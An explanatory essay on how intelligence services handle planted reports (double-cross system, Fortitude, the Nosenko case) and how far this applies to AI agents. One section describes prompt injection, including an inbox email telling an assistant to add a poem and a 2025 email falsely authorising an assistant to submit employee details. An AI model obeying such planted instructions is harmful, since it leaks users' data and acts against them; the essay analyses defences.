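# Planted reports: what intelligence services learned about deception and about separating analysis from decision, and how far it applies to AI agents

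## How intelligence services and AI agents handle reports that may be planted

An intelligence service gathers information that other governments and groups try to keep secret, and passes it to officials who must decide what to do. Some of those governments know where the service looks and leave things for it to find, such as a false document, a double agent with a prepared story, or a dummy installation under a satellite's path. A planted report is any item that an adversary has placed where the target will find it. It usually looks genuine, and officials often have to act before anyone has determined whether it is.

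AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, now face a similar problem. An agent reads web pages, emails and files for its user, and an attacker may have written any of them. Intelligence services have dealt with planted reports for much longer. In most services, some people collect information, others judge what is true, and others decide what to do, whereas a simple agent does all three itself.

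### Denial and deception

Denial means stopping an opponent from collecting true information, for example by encrypting radio traffic or parking missiles under netting. Deception means putting false, or true but selected, information into an opponent's channels to change what the opponent believes or does. A channel is any route by which information arrives, such as an agent, a radio intercept or a photograph. Bruce (2020) distinguishes denial from deception in much the same way in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, his history of American work on the subject, in which he took part as an analyst. He counts "true but tailored" information as deception, and social media as a channel.

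Deceivers pass a good deal of accurate material, called the feed, to earn trust for the few false items, because a channel that carried only falsehoods would soon lose its credibility. *Deception 101*, Caddell's primer for the US Army War College, adds that deception is intentional and that the deceiver seeks an advantage from it. An honest source with a poor memory therefore misinforms without deceiving. The difference matters a great deal to whoever reads the reports, because there is no particular reason for honest mistakes to agree with one another, while a deceiver who controls several channels can put the same story into all of them.

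Denial and deception often occur together. From the late 1940s, the Soviet Union built deep underground wartime command posts for its leaders near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow. The builders concealed what lay below ground (denial) and made the sites look like research facilities from above (deception). According to Bruce, a US Air Force group established the sites' real purpose only in the early 1980s, after comparing ten years of imagery for changes and anomalies.

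The US Army distinguishes two kinds of deception in a 2019 manual summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Ambiguity-decreasing deception makes the target certain of something false. The planner works out what the enemy commander already believes and shows him evidence for it, which the Army finds often succeeds against strong-minded commanders who accept risk. Ambiguity-increasing deception makes the target unsure, causing delay, paralysis or forces scattered over too many places, typically when the commander is indecisive and avoids risk. More scepticism protects a reader against false certainty, but a reader who doubts everything ends up with the uncertainty that ambiguity-increasing deception is meant to create.

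### One report's path through a service

Suppose an engineer in a foreign defence ministry tells an American officer that his government has stopped work on a new missile. The CIA calls this kind of collector an operations officer, and its *About the Clandestine Community* describes the job as living under cover and building personal relationships with foreign sources. The collector knows more about the engineer than anyone who handles the report later will, such as his name, how they met, what he wants in return, and whether he has started to drink. But the collector probably knows less about missiles than they do, and may not know what the satellites show.

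The report goes next to a reports officer, or "collection management officer", who links the field with the people who make foreign policy. Reports officers find out what analysts and policymakers need to know and pass those questions to the collectors. According to the CIA's *Collection Management Officer*, a job advertisement, they also evaluate what comes back and make sure it goes out in a form that protects the source. In the engineer's case, that means removing his name, his post and any detail that could reveal either. A source label replaces them with a short note on where the report came from and how far to trust it. After this stage, hardly anyone can compare the report with what is known about the engineer himself.

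The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, regulates the labels that analysts attach when they cite a report. Under its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a label may cover the source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and "possible denial and deception". An analyst who substantially changes a label must mark and explain the change. When an agency makes a less secret copy of an assessment for a wider audience, it may shorten or remove the sourcing. It removes all sourcing before public release, so the readers with the least other information also get the least warning.

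The analyst receives the engineer's report among many others. *Analysis*, a chapter in the 2005 report of the US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, cites a 1994 study in which analysts on average had to scan 200 to 300 documents in two hours each day, which left about half a minute for each.

Analysts also haven't always learned much from the label. In February 2004 The New York Times (2004) reported that the CIA had historically kept its analysts from learning much about the identity of sources, and that it now planned to disclose more. According to a news report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *CIA Alters Sensitive Information Policy*, analysts learned how reliable a source was but nothing about his access, that is, whether he had seen something himself or heard it from somebody else. They wanted to know about sources' access rather than their names. This is the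 detail that matters most for deception, because an engineer with a perfect record can pass on, in good faith, a story that his own government has spread around the ministry. A note on his access might alert the analyst to this, but a reliability rating would not.

A service can test both the informant and the content of his report, but different people do each test. The Butler Report, the 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, describes both in extracts printed by The Independent. In source validation, the service checks whether the informant's information is consistent, how much he wants money, and whether he intends "at any stage" to deceive. Analysts then assess the facts in the report in their own right and put them in context with other facts. Only the collecting service knows enough about the engineer to validate him, and only the analysts see enough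 other material to notice that the missile factory has just doubled its order for steel. A deceiver may therefore be able to convince each group separately without ever facing anyone who has all the evidence.

The analyst writes a finished assessment from many such raw reports. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to distinguish reported information from assumptions and judgements, and to express likelihood in fixed terms ("likely" means 55 to 80 per cent). The decision maker might read that the missile programme has probably stopped and, in a separate sentence, that the analysts have moderate confidence in this. The engineer's report is now only part of the basis for the word "probably". Warnings can also disappear at this stage. The CIA's *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004) cautioned analysts about caveats "lost in the editorial review process", because policymakers use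 caveats to gauge the risk of relying on a judgement.

According to the UK Government's *National Intelligence Machinery*, a public guide from 2006, the British collecting agencies send single-source reports directly to government departments, alongside the all-source assessments that the Joint Intelligence Committee issues. Officials who read the single-source reports have to assess them themselves, without an analyst. The government warns these readers that when information is sparse, they run a higher risk of being deceived, or of being misled by a source who wants to influence more than to inform.

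President Reagan's National Security Council staff had a similar worry in the early 1980s. Bruce recounts that they noticed themes from Soviet propaganda aimed at Western academics and journalists also turning up in secret reports, often under the heading "unevaluated intelligence". They began to wonder whether the intelligence agencies were unwittingly giving Soviet disinformation the authority of a secret source.

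### Why services divide the work

Most of the concealment is meant to keep sources safe. Each additional person who knows the engineer's name could betray him, and the risk is real, since five American spy cases became public in 1985 alone. The UK Government generally keeps sources secret from readers, along with many of its agencies' techniques.

Another reason is skill, since few people can both win the confidence of a frightened engineer and judge the thrust of a rocket motor. In *Analysis*, the 2005 commission also defended separate analytic units, arguing that they compete and so produce a diversity of views. But it found a drawback to separation, "analysts who do not understand collection". An analyst who knows little about how a service recruits agents will not easily imagine how an opponent might plant one.

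Intelligence services separate analysts from decision makers because a decision maker may want a particular answer. A minister who has staked a reputation on an arms treaty, for example, will want to hear that the missile programme has stopped. Under ODNI's standards, analysts must not let a preference for a particular policy influence their judgement, and the British describe the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments as "not policy documents". This analyst-decisionmaker split matters for deception because ambiguity-decreasing deception exploits what the decision maker already believes. The split cannot remove the danger, since analysts have expectations too.

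In practice the separation is also incomplete. Senior officials from the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Treasury sit on the Joint Intelligence Committee beside the heads of the agencies. In 2004 the CIA told its analysts that they needed to know their readers' policy agenda to ask the right questions. How closely analysts should work with leaders is still disputed.

### What an AI agent is and how prompt injection works

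A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. After the user types a request, the model writes a call to a tool, such as a web search or a command to open an email. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model continues from there, calling more tools until it produces a final answer.

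Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise the day's inbox, and the software fetches twelve emails and places them after the request. The emails are untrusted content, meaning text the agent reads but neither its user nor its developer wrote. Eleven are ordinary, but the twelfth, from a stranger, includes a line asking any assistant that summarises the mailbox to finish with a poem about the sea. If the agent adds the poem, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in untrusted content as if its user had given them.

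This can happen because the request and the emails reach the model as one run of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C contrasts prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent the older attack by passing in the form's contents as data that the database will never run. A language model has no such separation between commands and data. Developers can train a model to give priority to the user's instructions, or mark off the outside text. These measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out, and David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever find a way to do so.

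Attackers have also learned to write more plausibly. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about company restructuring. The email told the recipient's AI assistant that the assistant was fully authorised to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In tests on ChatGPT with one particular user request, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI reports that filters placed in front of an agent usually miss attacks this well developed, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

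Most of the attempts OpenAI knows of to extract private information from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. For the rest, OpenAI relies on limiting what a misled agent can do, for example by blocking a transmission or asking the user to confirm it. David C also recommends emphasizing such limits, and some developers go further by using separate models for reading and acting.

### False belief and obeyed instruction

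A planted text can make its reader believe something false, or it can make its reader obey. (For a language model, "believe" is shorthand for treating a claim as true in what it writes and does.) In the inbox example, suppose the stranger's email contains no instruction and only states, falsely, that Friday's residents' meeting has moved to Monday. The assistant puts the new date in its summary, and the user misses the meeting. The assistant has done what its user asked, but it has the date wrong. In the poem example, the assistant may have every fact in the mailbox right and still fail, because it follows a stranger's instruction.

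A defence against one of these failures can do nothing about the other. If the developer stops the assistant from sending, deleting or buying things, a stranger's order can do much less harm, but the assistant can still repeat the wrong date in a summary. Better fact-checking might catch the wrong date, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from writing the poem, because a request for a poem is neither true nor false.

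States deceive each other by creating false beliefs. To move an enemy army, the deceiver has to mislead its commander about the situation and wait for him to choose the wrong course himself. An analyst who reads "disregard earlier reports and advise withdrawal" in an intercepted letter feels no pull to comply, and will more likely ask who wrote it and why. A forged order is perhaps the closest equivalent to a prompt injection, but it still works only if the recipient has a false belief about who signed it.

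With AI agents the two effects can combine. The restructuring email gave instructions and supported them with a false claim of authority. OpenAI concludes from such attacks that developers should think of an agent as they would a customer service clerk who can issue refunds and will hear lies from some callers. The comparison fits that email well but fits the poem less well, because the stranger told no lie there. A human secretary with the same twelve emails would have read the line about the sea and carried on with the summary.

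## The British double-cross system and the Normandy deception, 1944

After Allied troops landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944, the German army kept strong forces further up the coast near Calais, where it expected a second and larger invasion. The Allies never planned one. German commanders expected it partly because their spies in Britain, who were actually working for the British, had reported troops preparing for it.

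Masterman (1972) wrote *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* as an internal report in the summer of 1945. He was an Oxford don who chaired the committee that supervised the spies' messages. He claims that the British "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". The British controlled only the agents, and Germany also had aerial photographs, intercepted radio traffic, prisoners, newspapers and neutral embassies as sources of intelligence. Masterman also limits the claim to the years between the fall of France in 1940 and the Allied return in 1944, when legal travellers could reach Britain only through Sweden or Portugal and officials could examine each of them closely.

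### Turning an agent

Most of the spies whom the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, sent to Britain ended up in the custody of MI5, the British security service. Cowden explains in *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* that the British could decrypt many German radio messages and used them to identify and arrest Abwehr agents. Some spies also arrived with the name of an emergency contact, who was almost always a man MI5 already controlled.

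A captured spy faced prison or execution, and many preferred to change sides. Others had disliked the Nazis from the start. Either way, the spy became a controlled source, meaning one whom the opponent runs. He kept writing or transmitting to the Abwehr, but MI5 decided what he sent.

MI5 gave each agent a case officer, who tried to keep the agent's pretended life close to a real one. If the Abwehr asked about factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or a stand-in travelled there and noted what a nervous spy could see. Masterman explains why with the example of a man who has invented his escape route. An interrogator asks him about the ferry, and he describes it as best he can, not knowing that he would have walked across a bridge. MI5 also needed the agent's willing help, because the Abwehr could ask about things that only he knew. It once asked an agent how his dead grandmother's estate had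 been distributed.

All this took a lot of people. A single parachutist might need a case officer, a radio operator, two guards and a housekeeper. The Germans paid for much of it, sending about £85,000 between 1940 and 1945.

MI5 had far less success with dangles, controlled sources who offer to spy so that the target will recruit them. It found Englishmen with German relatives and a grievance against their own government, and placed them where the Abwehr would notice them. The Abwehr almost never recruited them, although it trusted much weaker agents it had found itself.

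### What each agent could say

Some of the information a double agent passed to the Germans had to be valuable to them, and MI5 could not judge alone what was safe to give away. If it disclosed the location of an aircraft factory and German bombers hit the factory the following week, the Air Ministry would be unlikely to let it continue. So in January 1941 the British set up the Twenty Committee, named for the Roman numeral XX, which is also a double cross. The armed services, MI5 and MI6 (the foreign intelligence service) were all represented on it. Its first instructions, quoted by HistoryNet, were to keep the agents "sufficiently well fed with accurate information".

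The committee met every week until May 1945, 226 times in all, and took only one vote. Its main rule was that no message went to the enemy without written approval from someone responsible for the subject. If an agent had to report on the airfield at Northolt, for example, the Air Ministry might strike out three-quarters of what he had seen. MI5 would then fill the gaps as best it could and submit the additions for approval too. The committee also compared the agents' reports. If two agents contradicted each other on something easy to check, the Germans would distrust one or both, but reports that matched too closely would also look odd.

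Too much caution also caused problems. In the summer of 1944 American counterintelligence officers took over a German agent in Cherbourg, Juan Frutos, whom they called Dragoman. The 212 Committee, a clearing committee on the British model, rejected so much of the material he was to send that he could not report troops passing visibly through the harbour. According to Cowden, he blamed local security and his informants, and his messages grew longer as he tried to cover the gaps. His German handlers praised him anyway and sent more detailed questions. Masterman came to think that the British had been too cautious as well. For years they had wrongly assumed that the Abwehr had other agents in Britain who could check the controlled agents' reports.

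Late in the war, the agent Tate's reports showed how true information can support a lie without confirming it. The British wanted to keep German submarines out of certain waters, so Tate reported minefields there that did not exist. He also reported the loss of real submarines, which the British had sunk by other means, before the Germans knew the details. When the Red Cross later listed survivors among the prisoners, the Germans could tell that Tate's informant had been right about the sinkings, but they could not tell what had caused them. Then a submarine happened to strike a real mine in the same general area, and the German navy closed 3,600 square miles of sea to its own boats.

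*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) cites one deception expert's estimate that a deceptive story should be 80 to 90 per cent true.

### The invented army group

By the spring of 1944 the Allies could not hide that they would invade somewhere between the Cherbourg peninsula and Dunkirk. The preparations were too large, and the range of fighter aircraft ruled out most other places. Fortitude South, the deception plan for this coast, therefore had limited aims. The planners wanted the Germans to expect the attack later than it would come, and at the eastern end of the coast rather than the western. After the real landing, they wanted the Germans to believe that a heavier attack would follow in the Pas de Calais, the region around Calais.

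The Allies had tried a similar deception in 1943, Operation Cockade, and failed. They pretended to prepare an invasion of France for that September, hoping to draw German aircraft into battles where many would be lost and to hold German troops in the west. German intelligence correctly judged that Britain lacked the forces to invade that summer. The planners of Fortitude concluded that they first had to convince the Germans that the Allies had a larger army. According to Daniel and colleagues, the Allies had 35 to 40 divisions available for a Channel crossing and pretended to have twice as many.

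Most of the extra strength belonged to the First United States Army Group, or FUSAG, which combined the real US Third Army with an invented British Fourth Army. When the Third Army left for France, a fictitious Fourteenth US Army was to replace it. The real troops for Normandy were mostly in the Midlands, the west and the south-west of England, but the planners pretended that the main forces were in Scotland, the east and the south-east, opposite Calais.

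A fictional army needed radio traffic to be convincing. In 1943 the British had given up an earlier plan for invented divisions because they had too few signallers to imitate their radio traffic. By the winter they had enough signallers, and operators began to transmit as if the divisions existed. The planners also used dummy landing craft, real troop movements and restrictions on visitors to parts of the coast.

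The agents supplied what a spy could plausibly see or hear. Masterman thought that German staff officers gave little weight to gossip from ministers and wanted facts they could interpret themselves, such as a division's new location or its issue of arctic equipment. Tate, whom the Germans believed to be working on a farm, visited another farm in Kent and made friends with a railway clerk, from whom he "obtained" the train arrangements for moving FUSAG to its ports. Another agent, Treasure, spent her weekends in Bristol and reported hardly any troop movements in the south-west, where the real army was gathering.

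A third agent, Bronx, had a telegraph code in which the sum of money she asked for showed where the invasion would come. On 15 May she wired her bank in Lisbon for fifty pounds to pay her dentist, which meant a landing in the Bay of Biscay in about a month. When the real invasion came, the Germans kept an armoured division near Bordeaux, though they may have had other reasons. In March 1945 they sent Bronx a new list of sums and asked her to do it again, which is perhaps better evidence that they believed her.

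### Garbo's message of 9 June

The Germans thought most highly of Garbo, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol, who appeared to run a network of informants, nearly all of them imaginary. On 9 June, three days after the landing, he told the Abwehr that he had consulted all his agents, and asked it to pass his report urgently to the High Command. He claimed that 75 divisions had been in Britain on the day of the invasion, when the true number was about 50. He pointed out that no FUSAG unit had appeared in Normandy, and concluded that the landing there was a diversion and that the main assault would soon follow in the Pas de Calais.

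On 11 June Berlin told its station in Madrid that every report from Garbo's organisation in the past week had been "confirmed without exception". The Germans therefore probably estimated Allied strength at close to Garbo's figure, which was about 50 per cent too high.

Troops moved accordingly. Just after the message arrived, the 116th Panzer Division received orders to go from north-west of Paris to the Somme, and the First SS Panzer Division went from Turnhout to Ghent, both towards Calais. An infantry division that had orders to leave the Somme, presumably for Normandy, had to turn back. By Masterman's count, seven divisions that the Allies had expected to meet in Normandy stayed near Calais for a fortnight. Newspapers later quoted General Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, as putting the number at fifteen. Daniel and colleagues write that powerful forces waited there for six weeks.

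Garbo's message reached people who already agreed with it. Also on 9 June, Field Marshal Rommel told the army in Normandy that the Supreme Command expected a big landing higher up the coast within days. That day the Japanese military attaché in Berlin reported to Tokyo that the separate army group in south-east England would probably land near Calais and Dunkirk. His reasoning was the same as Garbo's, and both depended on FUSAG. The months of small reports that had built up this imaginary army group may have mattered more than Garbo's single message.

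The fighting in Normandy made the deception more convincing for a while and did not expose it. The agents had usually reported real units before they left England for France. German interrogators could confirm these reports from prisoners, which made the agents' reports on the divisions still in England, real and imaginary, look equally accurate. The supposed threat lasted beyond the summer, and the Japanese attaché in Stockholm did not report that FUSAG had broken up until 25 October.

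### How the British knew what the Germans believed

The British could see what the Germans made of their false reports, which a deceiver normally cannot do. Their sources included Ultra, the British name for intelligence from decrypted German messages. Through these sources they followed the agents' reports to Berlin and learned how the Germans rated each one. Masterman refers only to "secret sources" because the codebreaking was still secret when he wrote.

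The British also had cruder signs to go on. If the Germans paid an agent well, they trusted that agent. The questions the Germans asked showed what they were worried about, and sometimes what they did not know. Before the invasion they asked nothing detailed about the artificial harbours the Allies were building for Normandy, so the British could be fairly sure the secret was safe.

The British acted on this information. In January 1944 they hesitated to use an agent called Brutus, because they suspected the Germans had seen through him. The secret sources showed otherwise, so the British gave him a leading part in describing the false army. The planners had expected Fortitude to collapse soon after the landing, once the Germans saw how large the Normandy force was. When the evidence showed that the Germans still expected a second invasion, the planners kept the imaginary force in place for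 nearly two more months.

A target who knows that the deceiver is watching can stage false reactions to mislead him. Daniel and colleagues therefore consider the most valuable feedback to be decrypts and other secretly obtained material, which reveal how an opponent thinks at a high level. John Bevan, who directed British deception, gave Ultra full credit for making the more complicated plans possible.

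### Why the Germans did not notice

The Abwehr let any officer recruit and run an agent. The officer's reputation, and probably his income, depended on how good the agent seemed. When someone in Berlin doubted a report, the agent's handler defended him most strongly. These incentives also explain why the dangles failed, since a handler gained more from an agent he had discovered himself.

The handler knew the agent best and so was best placed to validate the agent as a source, but he also had the strongest reason not to do it honestly. His superiors could not easily make up for this, because they rarely knew enough about a case to notice when a report contradicted something the agent had written months before. The Abwehr often passed reports on without grading them, and Masterman suspected that it sometimes left out the source altogether.

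The British once ran an agent badly on purpose, so that the Germans would recognise him as a double agent, form a false idea of British methods and trust the other agents more. The mistakes were blatant, but the Germans went on believing in him. They also kept trusting agents whose reports proved wrong. After several false warnings of an invasion of Norway, they seem to have decided that the Allies had changed their plans or that an honest agent had fallen for a British trick, both of which were easier to accept than the idea that he had been lying for years.

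Masterman admits that British case officers also grew too attached to their agents. But a central section of MI5 controlled all the cases, and the officers in charge could overrule the case officers. He also insists that the British staff were personally honest, though readers may discount this a little because he was one of them. But the British could be fooled in the same way. For several years the Abwehr controlled all the Allied agents in Holland through their radios, while MI5 was doing the same to the Abwehr.

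Reports on Allied strength went to Foreign Armies West, the branch of the German army staff that studied the Western Allies. According to a well-known story, its analysts inflated the count because they had discovered that a rival Nazi service was cutting their figures before Hitler saw them, and they raised the figures in advance to compensate. Historians dispute this, and the physical evidence suggests that British deception was mainly responsible. Allied troops in Italy captured a German map of the Allied forces in Britain as of 15 May 1944. It closely matched the false British picture, and most of its information came from the double agents, especially Garbo and Brutus. A German recognition booklet from France had coloured drawings of the badges of invented divisions. Analysts who only wanted a bigger total would not have needed the particular divisions that British planners had invented.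 The story could still be partly true, since analysts who wanted high figures would have accepted doubtful units more readily, but the deception is enough to explain most of the excess.

The Allies knew that Hitler feared an invasion of the Balkans and repeatedly exploited that fear. Threats to the Balkans and Norway helped keep troops there that he needed in France. On the Channel coast, he and most of his generals thought Calais was the most likely target but never ruled out other landing sites, and they kept forces spread from Belgium to Cherbourg. Daniel and colleagues place the result about three-quarters of the way from complete confusion to complete conviction.

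### Why it is easier to reinforce a belief

The Germans already thought an attack near Calais likely, so the British only had to give them more reasons to believe it. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, argues that reinforcing a target's existing belief is far easier than changing it. He draws on experimental psychology, which finds that people need more evidence to recognise something unexpected than something expected. Intelligence also arrives a little at a time, and a single report is rarely strong enough to overturn an established view, so the analyst fits each report into that view. Once the view is in writing, both the analyst and the organisation have a reason to defend it.

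First impressions can persist even after the evidence for them is discredited. In one experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones. The experimenters told some of them that they were doing well and others that they were doing badly, regardless of how they had done. Even after the experimenters admitted this, the participants tended to keep believing what they had been told about their ability. Heuer infers that a double agent's reports may continue to influence an intelligence service after it discovers that he is a double agent.

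People also put more trust in a few reports that agree than in a larger number that partly conflict, so a deceiver has reason to control as many channels as he can. MI5 controlled all the German agents in Britain. In the Mediterranean, independent German agents kept reporting what they saw, and the British found deception there harder and less predictable.

A deceiver who has to change a belief needs a different method. Heuer advises starting with strong, obvious evidence and quickly adding more, before the target can explain it away. The British did roughly this in 1943 to draw German attention away from Sicily, the obvious next target. They left a corpse off the coast of Spain carrying false papers that pointed to Sardinia as the target, and supported the papers with rumours and other signs. Hitler saw the report on the papers and changed his orders.

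Heuer acknowledges that laboratory findings may not apply to intelligence work. He discussed them with experienced analysts, who recognised the same habits in their own work, and he repeated several of the experiments informally in class. This is reasonable support, but it doesn't show how often these habits determine the outcome of a real case.

### How typical the case is

Heuer cites Barton Whaley's 1969 study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases in which somebody tried it, and in 79 per cent of the cases the deceiver exploited what the target already believed. Some warning reached the target in every case.

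These figures may overstate how often deception works, because failures are easy to miss. A false report that everyone ignored leaves little evidence. If half of 100 deceptions work, but historians find 45 of the successes and only 5 of the failures, they will report a success rate of 90 per cent. Some successes are missing too, since a target who never discovers a deception cannot report it, and the deceiver may keep quiet. Britain and the United States had not yet opened their wartime deception files when Whaley did his work. The true rate could be lower than 91 per cent or, less probably, higher. Later versions of Whaley's data also include more cases, so these percentages apply only to this set of 68.

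The 79 per cent figure also does not show that reinforcing a belief works better than changing one, only that deceivers did it more often. A success rate of 91 per cent leaves at most about six failures, and Heuer does not say which kind they were. If all six were attempts to change a belief, they would support him strongly, but if most were attempts to reinforce one, they would not support him at all. The argument that reinforcement works better therefore still rests mainly on the psychology.

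Fortitude was exceptional, and Masterman warned his successors not to expect such luck again. The British held an island, controlled every enemy agent on it and could read the enemy's messages about them. German air reconnaissance, which might have exposed the false camps, had declined. Even so, the system nearly failed. In May 1944 the Germans lured one of their intelligence officers from Lisbon back to Germany and arrested him. He knew that Tricycle, one of the best double agents, worked for the British, and he knew enough about Garbo to endanger him too. MI5 had to shut down Tricycle's network and hope that the officer would not talk before the invasion. It also worried about Ostro, a German in the Iberian peninsula who sold the Abwehr reports from invented agents in England. Nobody controlled Ostro, and he might have named Normandy by a lucky guess.

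It is also hard to say how much difference the deception made. Roger Hesketh, who helped to carry out Fortitude, warned against claiming too much, like Aesop's fly, which sat on the axle of a chariot and took credit for the dust. The Germans had other reasons to guard Calais, including the launch sites for their V-weapons, and there is no way to test what they would have done in June 1944 without Garbo's reports.

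Another gap in the historical record affects the lessons people can draw from it. Historians write far more often about deceptions that worked than about true reports that a service dismissed because it suspected a trick. Heuer thinks such dismissals may be common, and in Whaley's small group of captured war plans, the targets rejected most of the genuine ones.

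## Nosenko and the Rabta fire: suspecting deception wrongly and rightly

In April 1964 the CIA locked up Yuriy Nosenko, a defector from the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. CIA officers believed the KGB had sent him to deceive them. They confined him for more than three years before the agency accepted him as genuine, and some officers never did.

*Nosenko* (Heuer, 1987) used the case to examine how intelligence officers decide whether someone is deceiving them. Heuer was a CIA operations officer during the dispute. He did not work on the case, but he later read the files. According to the CIA's memorial article, *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, he first found the argument against Nosenko persuasive, and then the argument for Nosenko. He began to wonder how two opposite conclusions could both look so well supported.

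### Golitsyn's warning

Nosenko was the son of a Soviet minister of shipbuilding, and his job was to watch foreigners inside the Soviet Union. In June 1962 he went to Geneva as security officer for a disarmament delegation and offered the CIA information. He had a wife and child at home and did not want to defect, but he agreed to meet CIA officers whenever he travelled to the West.

When Nosenko returned in January 1964, he wanted to defect at once. He also said he had been responsible for the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had assassinated President Kennedy two months earlier. Oswald, a former US marine, had lived in the Soviet Union, and the commission investigating the murder urgently needed to know whether the KGB was involved. Nosenko said it was not, and that it had never even questioned Oswald about his work as a military radar operator. CIA officers found this hard to believe.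 They also thought it too lucky that the one man who could tell the story was already their agent.

By then they had suspected him for some time. Anatoliy Golitsyn, another KGB officer, had defected in Helsinki six months before Nosenko's first approach. Golitsyn reported that the KGB had an agent at the top of American intelligence, but could not say who. He expected the KGB to send somebody to discredit him, and to use false defectors and double agents to advance that agent's career. In 1962 Nosenko described about ten KGB operations that Golitsyn had already reported, although the two men had worked in different branches. CIA investigators concluded that Nosenko had come to lead them away from the agents Golitsyn had partly identified.

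James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, and officers in its Soviet Bloc Division developed this suspicion into a "master plot" theory. They thought that a Soviet agent high in the CIA was telling the KGB about all the agency's Soviet sources, and that the KGB controlled many of those sources. They eventually applied the theory to about a dozen defectors and agents.

The fear had some basis. Kim Philby, who had run British counterintelligence against the Soviet Union, fled to Moscow in January 1963 after nearly 30 years as a KGB agent. Heinz Felfe had held the equivalent job in West Germany while working for the KGB, which used a double agent to make him look successful. The Soviets had also arrested two of the CIA's best sources in Soviet military intelligence, Pyotr Popov in 1959 and Oleg Penkovskiy in 1962, and the CIA was still trying to find out how the two men had been caught.

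### Confinement and clearance

The CIA brought Nosenko to the United States in February 1964 and at first questioned him without showing its doubts. In April, with the Attorney General's approval, it confined him and began hostile interrogation. At the end of the year it moved him to a specially built unit at Camp Peary in Virginia. According to Heuer, the interrogators used psychological intimidation and physical hardship but never physical abuse. They manipulated a lie-detector test to increase the pressure on him to confess, and this made the test's results useless.

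In February 1967 Tennent Bagley, the deputy chief of the Soviet Bloc Division, set out the case against Nosenko in an 835-page report. He described hundreds of gaps and contradictions, but Nosenko had not confessed and nobody had found the supposed Soviet agent. The search for that agent permanently damaged the careers of several innocent people. Investigators first suspected officers with Slavic backgrounds and long experience of the Soviets, and at one time or another some investigators suspected even the CIA's director. Operations against the Soviet Union also suffered, partly because officers feared that the agent would betray anyone they recruited.

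Later that year Richard Helms, the director, gave the case to the CIA's Office of Security. Bruce Solie, a security officer, spent nine months questioning Nosenko in a friendly way and concluded in October 1968 that he was genuine. The Soviet Bloc Division, now under new leaders, asked three of its officers to review the case again. They agreed that if any of them considered a discrepancy important, the other two had to address it. They found only 14 such discrepancies among the hundreds in Bagley's report. The three voted two to one for Nosenko, and even the dissenter became much less certain. In March 1969 the CIA hired Nosenko as a consultant. Helms gave Solie a medal for rehabilitating Nosenko, about four years after giving Bagley one for building the case against him.

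Angleton never accepted the decision. In 1981 Bagley asked a new director to reopen the case, but Jack Fieldhouse investigated and rejected his arguments one by one. Bagley still argued in his 2007 book *Spy Wars* that the KGB had sent Nosenko. By 1987 Heuer thought the master plot impossible to believe, because no later defector had reported anything like it in more than twenty years. Bradford Westerfield, who reprinted Heuer's article, thought that clearing Nosenko so convincingly had helped make the CIA reluctant for years to suspect even Aldrich Ames, an officer who really was working for Moscow.

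### Five tests of good faith

Heuer sorts the arguments about Nosenko into five tests, each of which can mislead. One is whether the opponent had a motive to deceive. Nosenko told the CIA that the KGB had caught Popov through the post. He said a maid had treated an American embassy officer's clothes with a powder, which set off a sensor in the Soviet postal system when the officer mailed letters for the CIA. If this was true, the KGB could have caught Popov without a traitor in the CIA. Officers who already believed there was a traitor decided the story was a lie to protect him, and took it as further evidence that he existed. Heuer objects that a motive shows only what an opponent could have done, since most people have the motive, opportunity and means to cheat on their taxes but do not.

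Counterintelligence officers more often look for anomalies, meaning anything in a story that departs from what they consider normal. Bagley did this and found many in Nosenko's story, because Nosenko had lied about his rank and exaggerated his importance. Nosenko also gave three different dates for joining the KGB, to hide that he had failed an exam in Marxism-Leninism and graduated a year late. But if the KGB had invented his career, it would surely have given him a single date to memorize.

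The CIA created some of the contradictions. In 1962 Nosenko said the KGB had recruited an American sergeant who repaired code machines. In its record of the meeting, the CIA wrongly described the man as a mechanic, and readers assumed he mended cars. When Nosenko corrected this in 1964, they criticised him for changing his story. His career really was odd, because influential family friends had got him into the KGB and his parents had saved him from dismissal. Heuer adds that no defection is normal, so anyone who looks for anomalies in one will find some.

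A service can also judge a new source by one it already trusts, which Heuer calls a litmus test. If the trusted source is wrong, the service may misjudge the new one too. Golitsyn's warning counted against Nosenko before anyone had properly checked Nosenko's story. Once officers had decided that Nosenko was false, they used him as a test too and suspected anyone who supported him. They also relied on Golitsyn inconsistently. He confirmed that he knew of Nosenko as a KGB officer, but Bagley still concluded that Nosenko had probably never been one.

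Solie relied mostly on the value of what Nosenko had revealed, reasoning that the KGB would not give up so much for a deception. In three of the most important cases that both defectors had reported, Nosenko's information was more detailed, and Western officers used it to shut down the KGB's operations. This is good evidence, but it depends on a guess about how much an opponent will give up. The British had passed accurate information to the Germans for years to make their double agents credible. Someone who believed in the master plot would therefore take a valuable secret from Nosenko as a sign that a large deception was coming.

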